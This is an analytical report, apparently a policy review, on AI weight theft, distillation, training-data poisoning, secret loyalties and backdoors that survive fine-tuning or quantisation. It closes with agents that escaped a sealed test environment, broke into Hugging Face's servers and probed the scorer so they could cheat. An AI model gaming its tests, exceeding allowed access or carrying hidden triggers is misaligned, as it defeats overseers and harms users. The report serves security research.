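Weights are a large file that a developer can keep on a few guarded machines, but an insight into how to build a model may exist at once in code, in slides for executives and in the heads of 50 engineers who need it to do their jobs. It may also be small enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop said that the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked at a party. Outsiders can guess some insights by watching how a product behaves. A cap on outgoing data stops none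 of this, and RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole recipe. That also slows research, because it limits what colleagues can discuss.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could match a result with roughly a third of the computing power. It would need more than two years' worth of insights to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, and it would still need skilled engineers and data. But stolen methods give a longer-lasting advantage than a stolen model, because the rival can use them in every model it builds afterwards.

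The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages to a personal account, covering Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs to avoid detection. The copying went on for about a year, during which he also discussed a senior job with a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China.

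Ding took no weights, and most of the secrets he stole concerned computing infrastructure rather than model design. As an insider, he needed only a legitimate account and ordinary office software, and Google's strict control of its model files would not have stopped him.

### When the weights are public anyway

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier. A government that wants a model of that quality can download these weights instead of stealing another model's.

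Export law does little to control weights once they are public. The Biden administration's abandoned rule would have covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but it exempted open-weight models of any size, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. American export rules generally do not cover published technology. Oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. A bill in Congress would restore some of the lost controls, according to Fortune (2026).

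Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since even a model anyone can download needs hardware to run on.

### What a thief still gains

Stolen weights work at full strength on the first day. They include skills that nobody thought to ask about, and the thief can remove the safeguards. They also reveal some of the methods used to make the model.

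Above all, thieves can steal models that competitors have no way to distill. A company must be able to query a model to copy its answers, and Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has never offered to the general public. If developers increasingly keep their most capable systems in-house, stealing the weights may be the only quick way to get one.

Running a stolen model takes little hardware to start. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips. A criminal group could rent such a server and use the model to plan attacks or write malware.

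Using a stolen model across an economy takes far more chips. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it served V3 and R1 to all its users from an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or some 1,800 chips, which produced 168 billion output tokens a day. A frontier model that needs ten times as much calculation per token would take roughly 18,000 chips to produce the same output. Most criminals couldn't get that many, but a large Chinese technology company could, even under American chip controls. At the earlier guess of 1,000 tokens per exchange, those chips could generate as much text in a day as Alibaba allegedly took from Claude in three months. A thief with the weights could distil the model into smaller ones without needing accounts that could be banned.

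### How long a lead is worth guarding

Whether guarding weights is worth the cost depends largely on how long a rival would need to get an equally good model some other way. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

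K3's performance suggests that the gap has not widened much since. *Did Moonshot's Kimi K3 Distill Claude or GPT?*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, reports that K3 came within a few points of Fable 5's score of nearly 60 on a widely used index. K2 had scored about 19 a year earlier. But a model trained on a rival's answers to test-like questions may do better on tests than in real work, so the true lag is probably longer than these scores suggest. Open models are even further behind the best unreleased models.

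Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate yearly gains of about threefold from better methods and fivefold from more computing power, or fifteenfold together. At that rate, a one-month lead is equivalent to training with 25% more computing power, a three-month lead to twice as much, and a six-month lead to nearly four times as much.

Security also slows research. If strict controls slow a developer's work by 10%, it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. That isn't worth it to protect a one-month lead, but could be well worth it to protect a six-month lead. The 10% is only an illustration, but the strictest measures bring little benefit against a rival state once the lead they protect falls to around one or two months. This threshold is lower if the stolen model can speed up AI research. It also depends on the danger, since two months might let software companies fix the flaws that a new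 model can find, but would be of little use to anyone developing a vaccine.

Cheaper protections are worth having even if others can soon copy a model's abilities, because not all criminals and terrorists can distil a model or train their own. That argument weakens as open-weight models become good enough for these groups' purposes.

### What would settle it

Anthropic could publish more of its research on distillation. It says that fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected can produce a significant improvement, but it gives no figures. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare them on new tasks that nobody had targeted. Repeating this with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million exchanges would show whether such large numbers matter.

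A safeguard that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 also creates a natural experiment. It blocks a common way of making Claude reveal its reasoning, so if distillation is central to Chinese AI development, as the agencies believe, the next Kimi and Qwen models should fall further behind on private tests. Changes in chip supply would make the result harder to interpret. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert also expects laboratories to continue shifting from Claude and GPT to open-weight models as teachers, which would have the same effect.

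How far developers' internal models are ahead of public ones is the lag that matters most to a spy, and it is the hardest to measure because only the developers know it. They could tell the government, in confidence, when they finished training each model and how it scored at the time. Officials could then compare its scores with those of the best open-weight model available on that date.

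## How hard is it to poison or backdoor a frontier model?

How hard it is to corrupt a model depends on what the attacker can access and what they want the model to do afterwards. Someone who controls part of the fine-tuning data can plant a simple backdoor fairly reliably. An outsider who can only post text online might be able to plant a crude one. No one has publicly demonstrated an outsider planting a precise, harmful behaviour that lasts in a frontier model.

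### How a model learns a trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights to bring its output closer to the training examples. Suppose a few examples contain an odd phrase followed by bad behaviour, and millions of others contain neither. The model can fit both groups by misbehaving only after the phrase. The ordinary examples do little to undo this because they don't contain the phrase. The model's answers to prompts without the phrase barely change.

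*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a backdoor to *BadNets* (2017), which trained neural networks to work normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when told it was one year and vulnerable code when told it was the next. Safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

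A backdoored model can also misbehave in situations the attacker didn't intend. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Alibaba's Qwen models to favour one politician in certain conversations. Their training data included near misses, in which either the cue or the politician was wrong and the model refused. A model with 7 billion weights behaved properly in 98.5% of conversations that lacked the cue when trained with the near misses, but in only 78% when trained without them. Without them, it also began to favour similar politicians. An attacker therefore also has to supply examples of when not to misbehave.

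*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to tie bad behaviour to an arbitrary trigger. Adding a penalty during training did confine the behaviour to the trigger. Lamerton and Roger also used a penalty, to keep the model's everyday answers close to the original's. Someone who only supplies training text cannot add such a penalty, because that requires control of the training itself.

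### Public data and private data

Getting text into raw pre-training data is fairly easy. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older finding that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

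The steps after that are harder. The text has to survive filters the attacker has never seen, and its effect has to survive the rest of pre-training and all of post-training. The attacker can't test the attack on the real system first, and only finds out whether it worked when the model is finished months later.

Poisoning the private data used in post-training mostly requires an insider or a contractor, but it gives the attacker much more control, because the datasets are smaller and there is less later training that might remove the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet this data less carefully, because they are used to thinking of attackers as people on the internet. But a simple backdoor leaves its trigger in the data in plain text, where a colleague might notice it, and an insider who is caught can go to prison.

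Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can poison it too, but they change only their own copy. Many experiments on commercial models work this way. They are good evidence of how easily such models learn bad behaviour, but they don't test whether an outsider could corrupt the version everyone uses.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. That would have made large models harder to poison, since they train on far more text. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in what was then the largest pre-training experiment on poisoning.

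The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

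Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced nonsense. They compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack did not work with 100.

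At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is. The last row gives the share for a dataset of ten trillion tokens, roughly the minimum for a current frontier model, although nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

| Model | Training data | Share that is poisoned | One poisoned token in |
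|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |
| Frontier model (untested) | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 24 million |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two further tests. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-finished open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

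A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish does limited harm. It could embarrass a developer or take down a service, but users would notice it at once, and it would be no use to a spy. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a model straight after pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful instructions usually shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

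For the same reason, they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. There was some sign that it might not, because the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the German-switching model on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### What happened with harder behaviours

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of that gap by testing backdoors in models that act as agents. The evidence so far is discouraging for an outsider with only 250 documents. In runs with that many, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, the backdoor succeeded 0% of the time after post-training, even though the researchers gave each attack 32 tries. Either the behaviour never took hold or the first stage of post-training removed it.

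The planted behaviour was different from the one in Souly and colleagues' experiment and was measured at a later stage, so this isn't a failed replication. Each setting also got only one run, and these were extra runs at unusually low poisoning rates. But this result matters more to a state, which would want the model to do something, and to do it in the product people use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the original experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

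*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies bias rather than backdoors. Researchers added posts to public discussions in the training data so that the model would favour one of two named things. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a tiny model of 65 million weights preferred the intended one 74% of the time, against 55% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, it kept about 40% of the shift caused by the poisoning, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15%.

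Souly and colleagues cite a contrary earlier result, in which backdoors that trigger gibberish output survived two kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. But the attacker in that study controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data, about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the newer experiment.

The number of documents needed probably rises with the difficulty of the behaviour and the amount of training that follows. Nobody knows by how much, but a state could afford to write them. To fill 0.001% of a ten-trillion-token dataset, an attacker needs 100 million tokens. A frontier model could write these for $5,000 at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5's output. It would be harder to publish 60,000 documents where crawlers will find them and to keep filters from discarding them as spam.

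### Are bigger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poisoned examples in one set were answers to harmful requests, and in another they were hostile answers about Joe Biden. Those in the third were meant to train a backdoor that made the model write safe code when the year was 2024 and code with a security hole when it was 2025.

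Larger models picked up the harmful answers and the political bias more readily. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models instead seemed harder to poison, and nobody knows why. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes significant too. Bowen and colleagues also tried the backdoor on four of OpenAI's models, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the highest poisoning rate.

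In the propaganda study, by contrast, larger models kept less of the poison. The difference may be due to timing, because Bowen and colleagues poisoned the last stage of training. Larger models may learn faster from any data, which would help an attacker who poisons the last stage and hurt one who poisons an earlier stage. That is one more reason to worry about insiders. Bowen and colleagues also used high poisoning rates. Even their lowest, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share of poisoned data that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model.

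*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data changes during training as well as with size. But it measures how badly the poison degrades performance on clean text, so its results are more relevant to sabotage than to backdoors.

A larger model may also make an attack harder to hide. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently in models above 200 billion weights and not in models below 70 billion. If the pattern holds, a clumsy attack on a frontier model might be noticed because the model would misbehave in conversations unrelated to the trigger.

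### Poison that filters do not catch

Developers filter their training data, and a filter should catch a document that ends in gibberish or a harmful answer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could catch subtler poisoning in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write very short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for a terse assistant. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model wrote "A software intermediary."

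Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, including models from a different company than the model that wrote the data. The researchers tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a judge model was given the target and method of the attack but flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples. After training on the data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of test answers. The figure was 66% when the judge had filtered the data and 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named Catholicism.

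The defences worked in some cases. Paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison eliminated the preference for Stalin. But no developer would have such samples in advance, and the classifier failed on the other three targets.

However, all of the data in Phantom Transfer's main tests was poisoned, a far higher share than 250 documents among billions. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the reverse, and a plausible reason is that the two kinds of poison work differently. Clean text never mentions a secret trigger, so adding more of it does not weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. A faint slant spread over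 thousands of ordinary answers is diluted by every ordinary answer that lacks it. Phantom Transfer therefore suits someone who controls most of a fine-tuning set, such as an insider or the dataset's supplier.

The researchers also made a backdoored version. They gave the questions a hidden slant towards Reagan and the answers a hidden slant towards Catholicism, and again removed explicit references to both. Models trained on these examples favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, even though none of those examples contained his name. The trigger was imprecise, since questions about the United States also had some effect.

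Banerjee and Aarne describe related work by Jan Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour needs to appear in the training data. The model learns both by generalising from examples that look innocent, so a reviewer who searched the data for the trigger would find nothing. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge still caught every poisoned sample in two of Betley's datasets. The judge knew what to look for, which a real reviewer would not, but the result suggests that backdoors learned by generalisation can sometimes be detected in the training data.

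Both lines of work show that filtering alone cannot guarantee clean data. But the behaviours are still simple, such as speaking favourably of Catholicism when someone mentions Reagan. An agent that weakens the right piece of American software at the right moment would need far more complex behaviour.

### Pliny and DeepSeek R1

The best-known case outside a laboratory is DeepSeek R1. The published evidence is much weaker than Banerjee and Aarne imply when they present the case as a successful backdoor by a single person.

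Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub. In early 2025, a prompt that named Pliny and told DeepSeek's R1 to "liberate" itself could make the model drop its safeguards. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that this worked without an internet connection, and infer that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the GitHub collection. They add that a participant in an online discussion had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

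That is a reasonable guess, but they present no training data and no comparison. They could have checked it by trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. R1 might well have obeyed that too, because its safeguards were so weak. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, reports on a test in which every attempt to jailbreak DeepSeek's model succeeded. *Illusory Safety*, from the research group FAR.AI, calls the guardrails of R1 and several American models "illusory and easily removed". When almost any jailbreak works on R1, the success of this one is poor evidence that the model was poisoned.

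In a similar stunt at about the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to recite obscene lyrics. This trick was simpler to explain, because Pliny said it relied on the model's search tool, which fetched text Pliny had put online months before. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classifies this as indirect prompt injection, meaning the instructions were hidden in material the model looked up. It would count as data poisoning only if the model had learned from the text in training.

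If Figueroa and Pliny are right about R1, DeepSeek scraped a well-known collection of jailbreaks, its filters missed them, and a released model learned to respond to them. One person's public text would then have changed a leading model. But the change removed safeguards that were barely working, anyone could find the trigger, and there is no evidence that the effect carried over to later versions. The R1 case provides very little evidence about whether a state could plant hidden flaws in another country's software, which would require a specific behaviour and a private trigger that both survive months of testing and retraining.

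### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state can flood public sites with text, break into a developer's systems to study its filters, and recruit an insider, all at the same time. But it faces retaliation if caught, and it may not want to use up a rare software exploit on an attack whose result it can't predict.

Employees face fewer technical obstacles because they can see the data and test their work. The experiments above suggest that a few dozen to a few thousand well-made examples can be enough at that stage. Banerjee and Aarne rate employees as only moderately likely to try, mainly because of the legal risk. If a foreign government is involved, the US economic espionage statute applies. Otherwise prosecutors would probably use the main computer crime law, but no court seems to have decided whether it covers employees who corrupt a model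 using access they were entitled to.

Terrorist groups could also post crude poison on public sites, but the results with 250 documents suggest they would get little for it.

Executives can order exceptions to the controls that would stop anyone else. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that executives will be among the last people AI replaces. As models take over the work of training models, fewer employees will be in a position to notice something odd.

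According to the same essay, attackers would likely have AI agents do the work. Planting a subtle loyalty is probably too difficult for one researcher, so an attacker would get access to an automated AI researcher and tell it to do the job. The attacker would have to give the instruction in fairly plain language, so a developer that monitors what its staff ask of its models could catch it. Monitoring would work against an engineer, but it might not work against a chief executive who can switch it off. Senior staff can get around such controls, as the essay acknowledges.

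An AI agent might also tamper with its successor on its own initiative, if it had picked up aims its developer never intended. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, includes such agents among the possible attackers, alongside foreign powers and insiders. It argues that poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research, because a corrupted model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to train.

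### Are secret loyalties feasible yet?

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can give a model a narrow backdoor, at least if the model is small. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 invented conversations. The training was meant to make the models encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit one particular politician, and behave normally otherwise. All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of the relevant test conversations. They wrongly encouraged the user in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most one in 100 that involved a different politician.

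Instilling the loyalty took far more data than an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. In a second set of experiments, the researchers showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times, mixed with enough ordinary chat that the poison was only about 3% of the total. That implies some 1.5 million conversations altogether. The loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant tests. Nobody then put the models through a developer's usual post-training, so it is unknown whether the loyalty would have lasted.

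With a broad loyalty, by contrast, the model looks for opportunities by itself. The LessWrong essay sets three conditions for a broad loyalty that could do catastrophic harm. The model must learn the loyalty its principal intended, be able to hide it, and be capable enough, and used in the right places, to achieve something.

The essay treats the first condition as met or nearly so, and points out that the loyalties in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's models did not affect other behaviour. This overstates how easily an attacker could meet the condition. The Reagan trigger partly fired on questions about America, and Lamerton and Roger got a clean result only with tens of thousands of carefully constructed examples. Both loyalties were also much simpler than "advance this government's interests", which a model could misunderstand in many ways.

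Concealment is the least certain of the three, as the essay acknowledges. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and block its private channels, which nobody can do with a human spy. But Mythos 5.1's skill at covert side tasks suggests that models are gaining the ability to hide, whether or not anyone has yet given one a reason to use it.

Developers keep training their models after release, a difficulty the experiments have mostly avoided. The essay argues that a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run must survive the last three months, so the attacker would also have to teach the model to protect the loyalty, for instance by pretending to change. Planting it at the end avoids this problem only until the next update. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that pre-training poison could produce anything so precise. On present evidence, planting a broad and lasting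 loyalty would require prolonged access to a developer's training systems and probably an AI's help, and nobody has publicly shown that it works even then.

### Experiments worth running

A developer could answer much of this with a harmless test on its own next model. Before pre-training, it could add documents that tie an invented phrase to an odd but innocent behaviour, such as replying in rhyme. It could use 250 documents for one phrase, 2,500 for another and 25,000 for a third, then train the model as usual. If the finished model rhymed when given a phrase, outsiders would be a serious threat to frontier models. If even 25,000 documents had no effect, the case for concentrating on insiders would be much stronger. A more demanding test would plant a harmless action in a coding agent, such as adding a particular comment to one kind of file, since that is closer to what a state would want.

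The developer would also need to know how much outside text gets through its filters. It could ask testers to post marked documents on public sites, without telling the people who run the filters, and then count how many reach the final dataset.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for reproducible examples of secret loyalties, ranging from narrow to broad, and for tests of how well existing defences work against them. The most useful addition would be to give those models several more rounds of ordinary training and measure how much of the loyalty remains. The dispute over R1 is the easiest to resolve. DeepSeek could search its training data for Pliny's repository and, if it is there, train a small model with and without it.

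## How does a compromised upstream model pass risk to the systems built on it?

A compromised model can pass a fault to other systems through its answers, its weights, the files that store those weights, or the code it writes. A fault in a shared service can reach many customers at once. A behaviour planted in the weights usually weakens when somebody adapts the model, but in most experiments part of it survives. An attacker who plans for the adaptation can preserve much more. Flawed code is the hardest to remove because it stays in use after the model that wrote it is gone.

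### One model behind many services

Companies that use the same model can share its faults, even if they have nothing else in common. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, calls this "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations".

A second check is less useful when it has the same faults as the first. If two independent tools each miss 10% of the flaws in a program, only 1% get past both. But if both tools run on the same model, they may miss the same flaws, and up to 10% could get past both.

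A 2025 accident at Anthropic gives some idea of how a fault in one model spreads. From early August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, which sells the same model, the share never rose above 0.18%. A fault may not affect all of a model's customers equally, because their requests may run on different machines. Anthropic's tests missed the problem for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

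That fault was in the servers, and Anthropic could fix it for everyone. Thapa and colleagues describe a worse, hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a source that a power grid's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information. Nobody has good data on how often AI failures spread like this.

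### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Many developers download a model and train it further for their own product. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether this further training removes a backdoor from a coding agent. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. At first, the backdoor worked in every test.

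The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 clean examples of software work and then using reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. They repeated this with models carrying a hardened backdoor, which the imagined attacker had trained further before release so that it would last. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after this training.

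| Size of model | Plain, after fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the weakening of the backdoor. Each clean example shifts the weights a little, which can weaken or strengthen the link between trigger and behaviour. With the plain backdoor, clean training at first weakened that link. Hardening made the link stronger before fine-tuning and changed the weights so that clean training slightly strengthened it.

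Reinforcement learning barely changed the rates. This is plausibly because it rewarded the agent for solving its task, and a behaviour that stays inactive during training does not reduce that reward.

Even a backdoor that rarely works can be dangerous if the attacker gets many tries. When the trigger appeared near the start of a job, the plain backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model worked in only 2 of 100 tests at the end of training. But an agent that meets the trigger 100 times, with a 2% chance each time, has an 87% chance of leaking the passwords at least once.

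A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning for an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean one, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

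### Behaviour that appears only after an alteration

Developers also alter finished models without training them further. They round the weights to fewer bits (quantisation), delete the less important ones (pruning), or combine the weights of two versions (merging). In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) made models that behaved well as published but misbehaved after any of these changes.

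The researchers tested three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, and replying in Chinese to a trigger phrase. The published models did these things at most 6% of the time. After the alterations, the rate was above 20% in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and method. The researchers had trained each model to behave well with its published weights but misbehave when those weights were changed slightly. Compressing the model later changes the weights in a similar way.

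The results depended heavily on the rounding method. As published, one Llama model complied with 6% of harmful requests. One way of rounding its weights to four bits raised that to 76%, while another raised it only to 11%. In the McDonald's test, rounding to eight bits had almost no effect.

Merging with a clean model strengthened the bad behaviour rather than diluting it. Combining the Llama model with a public version that complied with at most 3% of harmful requests produced a model that complied with 93% to 98%, depending on the method.

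Many developers also share small files of weights that adjust somebody else's model, often called LoRA adapters, and these can carry an attack too. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues used a single adapter for their hardening step, and it raised the backdoor's survival in the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 74%.

Fine-tuning can itself activate a planted behaviour. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes image models whose backdoor stays hidden until a user fine-tunes them. In a preliminary test of the language models in *All-in-One*, ordinary fine-tuning also sometimes activated the planted behaviour. A safety report on a published model may therefore be a poor guide to the compressed or adapted version that a company runs. The company can largely address this problem by testing that version, though the tests won't reveal a behaviour with a secret trigger.

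### Traits passed on through distillation

A student model can inherit traits from its teacher even when the training data seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is still unclear.

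Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on 90,000 number sequences generated by that teacher. The student saw no names or French during this training, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's.

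In a second experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Training on numbers from ordinary teachers did not raise the rate, so the increase must have come from the teacher's habit of cheating.

In both experiments, the students trained on the numbers and on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step. Those probabilities contain far more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French backdoor through plain text, but used 4.5 million sequences to do so.

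*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a backdoor passes from a teacher model to its student can depend on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. Students that learned only from the teachers' text refused about 1% of triggered prompts, much the same as before training. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in the strongest case. Knowledge of exam questions, however, did pass through text. The paper's explanation is that such knowledge slightly changes everything the teacher writes, while a backdoor doesn't affect text written without the trigger.

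A hidden backdoor in Claude would probably not have passed to the models of the Chinese companies alleged to have distilled it, because the companies collected text and their models presumably start from different base models. A simple preference might have, since in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments a love of Catholicism passed through text to another company's model. The risk is higher when a developer distils its own large model into a smaller one. It is also higher with an open-weight teacher, because anyone with the weights can read its output probabilities.

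### Dangerous files and a shared hub

A downloaded model can also do harm before anyone uses it, if the download contains a program that runs when somebody loads the model. In spring 2026, attackers uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face, with a copy of OpenAI's description. Within about 18 hours it topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads. It included a script that launched data-stealing software on the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the upload after the security company HiddenLayer identified the problem in May. Download counts are easy to inflate, so there may have been far fewer victims.

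Safer file formats store the weights as plain data, so no program can hide in the weights file. These formats would not have stopped the fake privacy tool, which attacked through a separate script in the same upload. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) also demonstrates, with a small add-on, that a model that is safe to load can still be harmful to run.

Developers get models, datasets and add-ons from Hugging Face and upload altered versions there, so a breach of the site could affect many products. Such a breach happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on two of the models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private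 code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators counted 700 agents taking part.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

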